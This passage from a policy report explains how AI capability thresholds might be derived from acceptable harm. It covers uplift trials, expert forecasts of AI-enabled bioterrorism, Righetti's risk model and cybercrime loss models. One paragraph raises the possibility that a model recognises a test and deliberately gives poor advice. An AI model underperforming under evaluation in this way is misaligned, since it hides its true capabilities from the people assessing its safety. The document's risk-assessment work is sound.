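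The participants also differ from attackers. Those in the laboratory trial were paid volunteers with a fully equipped laboratory, and they did not have to buy suspicious materials, hide from the police or combine the separate tasks into one project. A real attacker would face these obstacles, which lower the chance of success with or without AI. But an attacker might work for years instead of eight weeks, and learn to use the models much better. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

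When a trial removes a model's safeguards, it measures what the model could contribute if an attacker got past them, so the result has to be combined with an estimate of how often that happens. Anterola and colleagues call this adjustment an exposure factor and set it to 1 for ordinary public access. They tried to apply their full method to biological attacks but found the evidence too limited to support a numerical threshold.

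Results also go out of date quickly. Two companies released new models while the laboratory trial was running, and Opus 4.5 had been out for about three months when Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. Such a trial takes longer than the time between model releases, so its results can help calibrate a risk model but can't be used to decide whether a new AI model is safe to release.

Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave differently. If it gave poor advice whenever a request looked like part of an experiment, the trial would show little uplift, and the researchers might not realise why. Long conversations with people doing real laboratory work are probably harder to recognise as tests than exam questions are, but a role-played terrorist plot may be easy to recognise. Anthropic said in the Mythos Preview system card that, late in testing, it had found oversights that could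 have led it to underestimate the model's abilities.

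## What experts and forecasters estimate

A laboratory trial can measure whether a model helps novices grow cells, but someone still has to judge how many people would use that help to start an epidemic and how many deaths would result. Expert elicitation is a structured way to collect such judgments as numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies prediction, has run two elicitations on AI and epidemics.

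### From a test score to the risk of an epidemic

The first, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 46 specialists in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME. Participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again for 13 hypothetical cases in which AI models had reached some stated ability by early 2026. In one case, models matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong.

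| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' results were similar, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. This is a little surprising because superforecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament mostly gave lower estimates of biological risk than the specialists did, except for natural pathogens (Williams, *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*).

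Under the safeguards in the last row, developers would keep the most advanced models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. Major economies would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. The median expert estimated that these measures together would remove about nine tenths of the added risk. A capability threshold derived from these answers would therefore depend partly on laws that no AI company controls.

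This survey comes closest to mapping a capability directly to a societal risk. The equation for added harm requires six estimates and a way to convert a test score into an attacker's chance of success. The participants made these judgments implicitly, estimating an exceedance probability directly from a test result. A government that would tolerate a 0.5% yearly chance of such an epidemic could use the virology result as a capability threshold, and forbid AI systems that reach it or allow them only with safeguards. The rise in yearly probability from 0.3% to 1.5% adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, twelve times the limit in the toy case.

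Keeping models below the test score, however, would not necessarily remove all of the extra 1.2 percentage points. If models had matched the top virologists by early 2026, AI would probably have advanced quickly in other ways too, and an estimate for that scenario includes the effects of those advances.

Models also met one of the conditions before the study appeared. In April 2025 the biosecurity group SecureBio, working with the institute, found that OpenAI's o3 matched the top virologists. The median respondent had not expected this until after 2030. Models had probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. By October 2026, Scharfman and Strahle (2026) had described AI models in *Biosecurity Strategy* as outperforming experts on laboratory troubleshooting. A threshold set at this level would have applied to the leading models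 within months of the survey.

Learning that the condition had been met should have raised the estimates a lot. A consistent forecaster's overall estimate is an average of the risk with the ability and the risk without it, weighted by how likely the ability is. Someone who gives 0.3% overall and 1.5% with the ability must think the ability is at most 20% likely, and should move to 1.5% on hearing that models have it. Yet when the institute surveyed another panel some months after the o3 result, the median was still 0.3%. This panel was made up of different people, and some may not have known about the result. They may also have considered the test less meaningful once models had passed it. The institute planned to question the original experts again, which would be a much better check.

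### Predicting the laboratory trial

The second panel had 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked them to predict the results of the trial by Hong and colleagues, in which novices attempted three core laboratory tasks with or without AI.

| | Success with internet only | Success with AI |
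|---|---|---|
| Median, whole panel | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' predictions fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate predictions, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. But the groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

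Forecasters in one survey underestimated how soon models would pass a written virology test, while those in the other overestimated how much models would help novices with lab work. This suggests that written test scores are a weaker sign of practical help than many of them had assumed, which is a reason to doubt the jump to 1.5%.

The second panel also estimated the risk in 2028 of a human-caused outbreak, including one caused by a laboratory accident, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. A quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more, so even the middle half of the estimates spanned a 200-fold range.

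This gap was only slightly narrower among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best. Their median estimate of the risk was 0.18%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.01% to 0.725%. When 65 of the panel answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it alone and nine raised it. The median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. The new answers were less spread out, but respondents had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so some may simply have moved toward the group. Most of the disagreement is probably about things the trial did not measure, such as how many people want to start an epidemic.

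Parry and colleagues also asked the panel to estimate the risk if a future trial found much more uplift. The median estimate was 0.7% if 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, and 1.3% if 50% succeeded with AI. In the equation, multiplying every attacker's chance of success by five multiplies the deaths by five, but these forecasters only about doubled the risk. Both answers are consistent with about a third of the baseline risk growing in proportion to novices' success, while the rest, such as the risk of accidents in professional laboratories, stays the same.

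These answers are enough to derive a capability threshold from a risk limit. If risk rises linearly from 0.3% at 5% success to 0.7% at 25%, a limit of 0.5% a year corresponds to a success rate of 15%. The developer would have to add safeguards once novices using its model exceeded that rate. The panel expected 7% in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030, so by its forecasts the threshold would not be reached this decade.

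The 15% threshold depends heavily on whose estimates the government uses. A forecaster who starts at 1% thinks the limit has already been exceeded. An estimate that starts at 0.005% and grows in the same proportion would stay below 0.1% even if every novice succeeded. A trial of the same size would measure a 15% success rate only to within about eight percentage points.

The median hides this because it stays at 0.3% whether the most worried quarter of respondents say 1% or 20%, while the mean could be several times higher. A government that wanted to cap expected deaths would have some reason to use the mean, but then a few alarmed respondents could largely determine the threshold.

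### The record on terrorism

Earlier panels have estimated the risk of terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, and enough time has passed to compare some of their forecasts with events. The best known is a poll of 85 experts by US senator Richard Lugar, then chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) put the combined risk of an attack with such a weapon at "as high as 50%" within five years and 70% within ten.

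*Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) re-examined the survey and noted that none of the attacks it asked about had happened. This is debatable for chemical weapons. Insurgents in Iraq set off a series of chlorine truck bombs in 2007, but the explosions caused most of the deaths, and the survey asked about "numerous fatalities" without giving a number.

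Booker and colleagues could not work out where the 50% came from. It probably came from treating the four kinds of attack as independent and combining their medians, which gives 48% for five years and 67% for ten. Lugar's report warns that the risks are not independent and that nobody can properly combine them this way.

| Attack | Median, next five years | Mean, next five years | Chance of none in 20 years if the median were right |
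|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 10% | 16.4% | 66% |
| Biological | 10% | 19.7% | 66% |
| Chemical | 15% | 20.1% | 52% |
| Radiological, affecting much of a city | 25% | 27.1% | 32% |
| Any of these | "as high as 50%" | | 6% |

The last column assumes that the risk stayed the same in each five-year period. Twenty years without an attack make the combined figure look too high, but would be expected if the median for biological attacks was right. Booker and colleagues call the experts poor predictors, which seems fair for the 50% estimate but too harsh for the separate estimates. In their own illustration, combining the survey with the record of no attacks lowered the mean ten-year estimate for a nuclear attack only from 29.2% to 23.2%.

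The variation in the answers is a more serious problem than the missing attacks. The kind of weapon and the length of the forecast explained only 8% of it, and much of the rest presumably came from differences between the people answering. Far more answers fell between 50% and 59% than in the bands on either side, and Booker and colleagues suspect that many experts wrote exactly 50%. People often say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea, and such answers raise the mean.

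Selection may have raised the estimates further. Lugar chose people he knew and respected, and people who worry about these weapons are more likely to make a career of studying them. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited more widely for its first survey, but only 46 of the roughly 1,500 invited experts finished. It had told them to expect 5 to 15 hours of work, which may have put off those who thought the risk negligible.

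Lugar stated plainly that the survey was not a scientific poll, but Booker and colleagues found that 105 of the 119 documents citing it used it without seriously criticising its methods or results. Only 14 mentioned how much the answers varied. The forecast rise from 0.3% to 1.5% could easily be cited just as uncritically. TIME reported in its headline that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely, though it added in the article that forecasts of very rare events are unreliable.

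A commission set up by Congress made a similar forecast in 2008, warning that without urgent action, terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013 (Kellerhals, 2008, *Biological Terrorism Threat Is Increasing, Report Says*). No mass-casualty attack of that kind followed. *Biological Threats*, a 2010 reply from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, argued that the commission had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism and that official scenarios used unrealistic values. The forecast is almost impossible to prove wrong because it applied only if urgent action wasn't taken, and the commission's defenders could answer that governments did act.

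### Why rare events are hard to score

A 27% forecast isn't wrong just because the event doesn't happen. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) made this mistake when it reasoned that 2010 would have to be a terrible year for Lugar's five-year estimates to be valid. Forecasters can be scored fairly only over many questions. They are well calibrated if events they call 27% likely happen about 27% of the time.

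Engineered epidemics are too rare for anyone to check forecasts of them against the historical record. If one forecaster puts the chance of an epidemic at 0.3% a year and another at 1.5%, it would take about 250 years without one for the record to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1. Equally strong evidence for 0.005% over 0.3% would take about 1,000 years without an epidemic. A single epidemic would be much more informative than a year without one, favouring 1.5% over 0.3% by 5 to 1.

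Superforecasters are identified by their accuracy on questions about elections, wars and prices, where most useful probabilities are well above zero. Someone can be excellent at telling 20% from 40% but unable to tell 0.01% from 1%. The laboratory trial was a sensible attempt at a more relevant test, but its 15 best predictors gave such different estimates of epidemic risk that the results could not identify whose to trust.

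AI forecasters also have difficulty with the conditional forecasts that a capability threshold needs. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists these among the remaining challenges, although it reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes a dashboard on which four leading models estimate the risk of epidemics and other disasters, and how some of these risks change with a general index of AI ability. Models can answer far more such questions than people can, and a general index should go out of date more slowly than a single virology test. But the four models' estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The median human expert's estimate on a similar question was 2%.

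Human experts also think faster AI progress would make such a catastrophe much more likely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, their median probability of one by 2050 was 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. This happens to be the same fivefold rise as in the first epidemic survey, but it is less useful for setting a threshold because "rapid progress" describes the state of the world, which a company can't measure by testing a model.

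### The same guesses under other methods

Defenders of elicitation can reply that every other method relies on the same guesses without stating them. One work that cites the Lugar survey calls weighing the costs and benefits of defence "a meaningless exercise" without an estimate of how likely an attack is (quoted in Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, 2024). A threshold written in words also implies such an estimate, and an analyst who starts from past attacks or laboratory trials must still judge how they relate to the attack in question.

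The reply is right but incomplete. Readers can check stated numbers for consistency, which is how they can notice that the second panel's baseline had not risen to 1.5%. But people trust a published number more than a vague phrase, as the history of the Lugar survey shows, and asking more people does not produce knowledge that none of them has.

Better surveys would help somewhat. Booker and colleagues recommend asking experts for a range as well as a single figure, and recording their reasoning. A survey could also ask separately about the number of attempts, the chance of success and the deaths per attack, to show where the experts disagree. Some of the answers could then be scored within a year or two, as the trial predictions were. Until then, a government that derived a threshold from such a survey should publish the quartiles beside the median. If the limit were 0.5% a year, readers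 would see that at least a quarter of the second panel, when first asked, thought the risk was already twice that.

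## A model of bioterrorism risk, run forwards and backwards

Righetti, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, estimates the yearly chance of a man-made epidemic from six inputs rather than guessing it in a single step, so that people who reject the estimate can find the input they disagree with. The model starts with the result of a laboratory trial and ends with deaths per year. It is probably the most complete attempt so far to connect an AI capability with biological harm to society.

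The model covers only viral epidemics caused by lone attackers. Lone attackers here are individuals or groups of up to five people who act without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation, and an epidemic means more than 10,000 deaths within three years. The model excludes anthrax, state weapons programmes and teams as large as Aum Shinrikyo's, so Righetti suggests reading the results as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI.

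### Six inputs and three groups of people

Righetti divides the world's working-age adults by education into people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and everyone else. For each group he multiplies:

deaths a year = people × yearly attempt rate × laboratory success × practical success × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

The first two inputs give the number of attempts in the earlier equation for added harm, the next three give the probability of success, and the last is the harm per success.

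The main AI scenario combines two capability thresholds. At the "AI Lab Coach" threshold, AI raises the share of science graduates who can complete a specified laboratory task by ten percentage points. At the "AI Ops Coach" threshold, AI helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges rates 7 out of 9. In an earlier RAND study, teams that had only the internet scored 3.5. The arrows in the table show what changes when AI reaches both thresholds and nobody adds safeguards.

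| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could succeed in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Of those, would also overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attacks a year (the rows above multiplied) | 0.006 → 0.012 | 0.0016 → 0.034 | 0.0005 → 0.010 |

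The bottom row adds up to about one attack every 120 years without the new AI and one every 18 years with it. Each attack has a 20% chance of starting an epidemic, and an epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average.

The numbers of people are the firmest inputs. American universities award about 435,000 science degrees a year. Righetti multiplies this by 25 to count graduates from past years, after allowing for smaller classes in the past and for skills that fade. He assumes that about 60% of these graduates could afford the equipment, then multiplies by 3.5 to 4 to include the rest of the world. This gives 23 to 26 million people, which he rounds down to 20 million.

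The chance of laboratory success is far more contested. For science graduates, an earlier panel of 12 experts had suggested 0–5%, the Forecasting Research Institute's survey implied about 1%, and error rates in other technical work implied 0.02%. Righetti chose 1%, with a range from 0.1% to 4%. The figure depends partly on how long attackers persist. He estimates that about half of them drop out each time the required effort doubles, so a third of those who spend a month on a plot go on to spend three months, and only 4% continue for two years. He based this estimate mainly on past terrorist plots and the survey, and also checked it against data on diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships.

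Practical success covers everything that a supervised trial leaves out, such as obtaining supplies and avoiding the police. Estimates from terrorism databases and from a simple model of the steps involved are both 20–25% for ordinary attackers. Anyone who has already succeeded in the laboratory is probably more capable, so the figure should be higher, but the report is inconsistent about how much. For graduates, the figure is 26% in its detailed tables, 33% in its summary and 50% in the text. The summary also labels these figures as the share "caught or stopped", although they are success rates. The table above uses 26%, which best reproduces the published results.

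Righetti chose the attempt rates mainly from the reference classes described earlier. He set the rate for biology PhDs at ten times the rate for graduates, because PhDs are more aware of the possibility and more likely to succeed. If people who would fail are as likely to try as people who would succeed, his rates imply about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide, including 0.6 by science graduates. The historical rate he works from is two comparable cases among graduates in 30 years, about a ninth of that 0.6. Part of the gap arises because the model counts anyone who puts in a month of work, and most such people would give up without leaving a trace. The gap still suggests that the baseline is more likely to be too high than too low.

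The chance of an epidemic is the hardest input for an outsider to check, because it rests largely on private conversations with experts, and he withholds the details because they are sensitive. He multiplies a 40% chance that some known design could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it and an 80% chance that it then spreads, and rounds the result from 16% to 20%. The surveyed forecasters disagreed so much about whether a suitable design exists that their answers formed two separate clusters.

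The estimate of deaths per epidemic comes from records of natural epidemics and ranges from 100,000 to 10 million. Most of the sources compared imply an average between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but leaving out epidemics that kill over 100 million people lowers the average to between 400,000 and 1.1 million.

### The results and the reviewers

Righetti gives each input a range, then runs a Monte Carlo simulation that draws a random value for each input from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this 100,000 times. The median result is the estimate, and the middle 90% of results form the interval in brackets.

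| | Without the new AI | With AI past both thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out an attack | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
| Deaths a year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Eleven reviewers: chance of an epidemic | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Eleven reviewers: deaths a year | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

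The added 12,000 deaths a year equal about $100 billion, using a US government agency's value for a life. Righetti notes that this would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups less likely to attack. Without the new AI, biology PhDs account for about three quarters of the attacks in the model, although they make only one attempt every 22 years. With the AI, science graduates account for 60%.

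Another scenario adds a third threshold, "Virus Discovery", at which AI helps to identify more dangerous viruses. This raises both the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic and the number of people it kills, without making more people capable of an attack. Expected deaths rise to 52,000 a year. In this model, therefore, teaching laboratory skills to novices is not the most harmful thing an AI system could do.

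Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the inputs in March and April 2025. Their medians were close to Righetti's, but they had read a draft of his reasoning first, which probably pulled their answers toward his. Individual reviewers differed so much that some of their 90% ranges for the same input did not overlap. The specialists expected a smaller effect from AI, with deaths rising from 5,000 to 7,000 a year.

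Some of the reviewers' objections concern the inputs that matter most. Three reviewers thought it too speculative to assume that AI would make more people willing to attempt an attack. Four thought that people with technical degrees are less likely to become violent extremists, and two thought they are more likely to. The model gives the most educated group by far the highest attempt rate. Another reviewer could not see how to separate practical success from laboratory success.

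Righetti also compared the results with the Forecasting Research Institute's larger survey, in which the median chance of an epidemic rose from 0.3% to about 2% in the most similar scenario. He had not seen the 0.3% figure when he made his estimate. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because he took several inputs partly from the same survey. The two figures also measure different things, since the survey included laboratory accidents and counted only epidemics that killed more than 100,000 people.

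### From tolerable deaths back to a laboratory result

Righetti does not run the model backwards. The calculation that follows is an illustration and not a proposed limit. Suppose a government would tolerate 1,000 added deaths a year from lone attackers. A ten-point rise in graduates' laboratory success adds 12,000, so if harm grows in proportion, the tolerable rise is:

10 × 1,000 ÷ 12,000 ≈ 0.8 percentage points

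If 1% of science graduates could complete the task without the model, a developer would have to add safeguards once about 1.8% could do so with it. Under the toy case's limit of 100 deaths, that share could rise by only 0.08 percentage points.

| Estimate used | Added deaths from a ten-point rise | Tolerable rise for 1,000 added deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti, central | 12,000 | 0.8 points |
| Righetti, low ends of both intervals | about 1,050 | 9.5 points |
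| Righetti, high ends of both intervals | 270,000 | 0.04 points |
| Eleven reviewers, medians | 6,000 | 1.7 points |
| Six specialists, medians | 2,000 | 5 points |

The limits from the two ends of the intervals differ by a factor of about 250. Pairing the ends this way assumes that whatever makes the risk high without the new AI also makes the risk high with the new AI. This is reasonable because the two runs share most of their inputs, but the result is not a true 90% interval.

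Even the central figure of 0.8 points is probably too high. The published death tolls are medians of the simulated results, while a limit on expected deaths applies to the mean. The intervals are roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, and a distribution of that shape and width has a mean about four times its median. Using means would cut the limit to about 0.2 points.

The scenario changes much more than the ten points, which is a larger problem than the assumption that harm grows in proportion. Righetti also doubles the laboratory success of biology PhDs, raises everyone else's tenfold, and doubles the willingness of the two less trained groups to try. With the values in the first table, the ten points alone produce about a third of the added attacks. Graduates' greater willingness produces another third, and changes in the other two groups produce the rest.

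If AI changed only graduates' laboratory success, the limit on that change would be about 2.6 points. But if AI doubled the success of biology PhDs, it would add about 1,500 deaths a year, which exceeds the limit on deaths even if graduates gained nothing. A company that tested its model only on novices would miss this risk.

The limit of 0.8 points applies to a model that helps with both laboratory work and planning. Righetti leaves practical success unchanged because he assumes that AI's help with planning roughly offsets the lower ability of people who get through the laboratory stage only thanks to AI. The limit could be looser for a model that taught laboratory skills but was useless for planning, though he does not estimate how much looser.

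In the trial Righetti imagines, participants work for three months with a budget and a reward for success. He also assumes that AI would raise attackers' chance of success by the same ten points as it raised the participants'. But he estimates that two thirds of the attackers who spend a month on a plot give up before three months are over, so AI would help them less than it helped the participants. It might, however, help those who carry on for a year more than a three-month trial could show, or persuade some of the others not to give up.

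It would also be hard to tell whether a model had crossed the limit. The imagined trial has 100 participants in total, but detecting even the full rise from 1% to 11% would take about 85 participants per group at the usual statistical standards. Detecting a rise of 0.8 percentage points would take more than 3,000 per group.

The trial by Hong and colleagues offers a rough comparison. Slightly fewer novices completed its core tasks with AI than without, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference was about 10 percentage points lower to 7 higher. If those tasks were a fair substitute for Righetti's, a ten-point rise from mid-2025 models would be unlikely, but a rise eight times the illustrative limit would still be possible.

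### Whether the evidence supports any number

Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a biological threshold that all the leading companies could share, but concluded in July 2026 that the evidence could not yet support a numerical one. They cite Righetti's account of the barriers to an attack but do not adopt his figures or assign their own values to the number of attacks or the deaths per attack.

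Their most basic objection is that nobody has observed any of the three quantities in the equation. For cybercrime, an analyst can use incident reports to correct a wrong guess about the number of attacks. But sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that their observed frequency is effectively zero. No one has measured the chance of completing every stage, and the number of deaths is hypothetical. Expert surveys can refine these guesses, but they can't show whether the guesses are right.

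They also looked for a test to use as the key risk indicator, but found none that covers the whole attack, leaves room above current scores and has support from several organisations. The Virology Capabilities Test meets the last two conditions but covers only one stage. Its scores rose from about 30% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 52% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, compared with 22% for human specialists. Anthropic's planning trials cover nearly the whole attack, but outsiders cannot repeat them. The trial results also do not rise steadily, as Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. That drop could reflect chance, a real decline or a model that recognised the test.

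The remaining difficulty is the structure of the model. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection. In an all-stages structure, the attacker must succeed at every stage, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. This is reassuring as long as AI helps mainly with information. If 90% of attackers can already manage the planning stage, perfect planning advice raises the overall chance by only a ninth, and the practical stages still stop most attackers.

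Some stages, however, have alternative routes, and any one of them is enough. If an attacker can try three routes with chances r₁, r₂ and r₃, and failing at one does not affect the others, then:

chance of completing the stage = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × (1 − r₃)

If a stage can be completed by any of three independent routes, each with an invented 10% chance of success, it succeeds 27% of the time. A modeller who counted only one route would use 10%. Anterola and colleagues think that two of the six stages have alternative routes. If both were like this example, multiplying the stages' chances while counting one route for each would understate the overall chance by a factor of about seven. Help from AI at any other stage would then cause about seven times as many added deaths as the model estimated, and the tolerable amount of help would be about one-seventh as large.

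The formula can also overstate the risk, because a lone attacker may have the time or money for only one route, and somebody who lacks the skill for one probably lacks it for the others. Anterola and colleagues consider the choice between the two structures an open question for experts, and suspect that the answer depends on the attacker. They also expect the practical stages to become less reassuring as AI design tools and automated laboratories take over work that used to require hands-on skill.

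Righetti's model has an all-stages structure at the top level, since it multiplies the chance of laboratory success by the chance of practical success. The specialists he interviewed did not think any single step would stop every attacker. They compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, which give protection as long as their holes don't line up, so he studied AI that weakens two barriers at once.

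The two reports disagree mainly about what to do with the evidence. Righetti also calls the inputs highly uncertain and says some of the uncertainty may never go away, but thinks decision-makers are better off with an explicit estimate. The inverted results mostly support Anterola and colleagues, because a company cannot decide whether to release a model using a limit that could be 0.04 points or 9.5 points. The forward model is still useful for deciding what to measure next. It gives companies reason, for example, to test how much AI helps trained biologists and to find some way to learn whether better AI makes people more willing to attempt an attack.

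Anterola and colleagues describe a possible future threshold. Experts would estimate how much an AI model helps at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates. The model would cross the threshold if, at the 90th percentile of the simulated results, it multiplied the overall chance of success by more than a set amount, such as two. Most of the help would have to come at the practical stages, since the models already do well at the informational ones.

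This rule is cautious because it would apply even if only a tenth of the simulated results showed a doubling. But more disagreement within the panel would trigger it sooner, even if the central estimate stayed the same. Like Anthropic's cut-offs, the rule sets a ratio without a baseline, so it would not limit deaths to any particular level.

### Other attempts

*Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (Kim and Potluri, 2025) proposes another simulation of biological attacks by people without state backing. It divides an attack into research, procurement, building and deployment, and calculates two scores. One is meant to resemble the expected casualties per incident, and the other the cumulative casualties in a place such as the United States. To compare the score per incident with a yearly limit, a government would also need to know how often incidents happen, so the attempt rate matters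 as much as it does in Righetti's model. Kim and Potluri also tabulate deaths and injuries from major events since 1975 for each biological agent. Averages from that record would be little help in estimating the harm from a deliberate epidemic, because none has happened.

The missing stage-by-stage estimates may come from a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI. According to Anterola and colleagues, the consortium is working on these measurement problems in connection with the EU's AI Act, and SaferAI, a French non-profit, leads its risk modelling.

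## Models of cyberattack losses

Cyberattacks happen every day and cause financial losses that victims can measure, so working back from acceptable harm to a capability threshold should be easier for cyberattacks than for engineered epidemics. Anterola and colleagues found the biological evidence too limited to support a number, but they completed the calculation for cyberattacks, starting from an estimate of what cybercrime already costs.

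### The cost of cybercrime today

*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It reviews 27 estimates, which range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. The highest, $22.5 trillion, comes from a 2018 RAND study and would equal about 22% of the world's income. That estimate assumes that every business in a sector loses the same share of its revenue as the businesses in a database of unusually serious incidents.

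Their own estimate has three parts: about $200 billion lost by businesses and public bodies, $200 billion lost by individuals, and $100 billion spent on prevention. The business figure starts with a British government survey in which 43% of firms reported a breach or attack within a year. About 16% of those suffered a bad outcome, such as stolen money, and their worst incident cost £8,260 on average. That works out at about $730 for each firm in the survey. The rest is scaling:

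$730 × 3 × 1.4 million firms × 1.8 × 32 ≈ $180 billion

The factor of 3 accounts for incidents other than the worst one, the factor of 1.8 for the public sector, and the factor of 32 for the size of the world economy relative to Britain's. The factor of 3 is a guess. The total would be about $60 billion if the worst incident were a firm's only cost, and $1.2 trillion if all of the roughly 20 attacks a year that an affected firm experiences were as bad as the worst.

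The figure for individuals comes from a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults, who lost an average of $49 each to six kinds of cybercrime. Lukosiute and colleagues adjust this average for inflation, divide it by the six kinds' share of all cybercrime against individuals, and scale it up to the world. Their table gives that share as 14% in 2024, but their calculation uses 30%, the share in 2019. Using 14% would raise the estimate for individuals to about $450 billion and the total to about $750 billion, which is still inside the interval.

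If cybercrime losses are $500 billion a year, AI would have to raise them by only 0.2% to add $1 billion a year, by 2% to add $10 billion and by 20% to add $100 billion. Nobody could detect a 0.2% rise when the true total could be as low as $100 billion or as high as $1 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that such totals are too uncertain to reveal AI's effect or to set thresholds. They would prefer a standing panel that tracks a representative set of crimes and looks for signs of AI use, such as AI-written code in malware or changes in whom scam operations hire.

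### From test scores to damage

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes six steps for getting from a test score to an amount of damage. The analyst chooses attack scenarios, breaks each one into measurable parts and estimates the damage without AI. The analyst then picks tests that indicate how much an AI model could help, asks experts what each score would mean for each part of the attack, and combines their answers by Monte Carlo simulation. The method is meant to support claims such as "above score X, expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year", which are needed to derive a capability threshold from an acceptable level of damage.

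A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each risk model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each stage of the attack, such as getting into a network or moving between its computers.

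Even the baseline takes a lot of guesswork. For ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, the estimate starts with about 700 criminal affiliates, who rent their software from larger gangs. It then counts only the estimated share who work in teams of about ten, attack companies of this size, both steal and encrypt data, and break in through flaws in public-facing software. That leaves about ten groups (range 1 to 40), each making about 200 attempts a year (range 75 to 500). The total is therefore about 2,000 attempts a year, but it would be 75 if both estimates were at the low end of their ranges and 20,000 if both were at the high end.

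The estimates of AI's effect are based on two tests. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. An expert looks at a task, assumes that attackers have an AI model that can solve it and every easier task, and estimates how one part of the attack would change. The expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence in that range. With ten parts and five tasks, this comes to 50 sets of answers per expert. Nine of the 43 specialists approached took part. They answered, discussed their differences in a workshop, and answered again.

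That took too long to repeat for every scenario. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts with different backgrounds, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

AI at the level of October 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. Expected losses fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But part of the drop seems to be an artefact, because the experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the average even where they expected little change.

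Human and simulated experts can be compared only on the small-company ransomware scenario. Their probability estimates differed by 6% on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. When the estimates are multiplied together, the humans' figure for the rise in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' figure. If the humans were right, the results for the other eight scenarios are probably too low.

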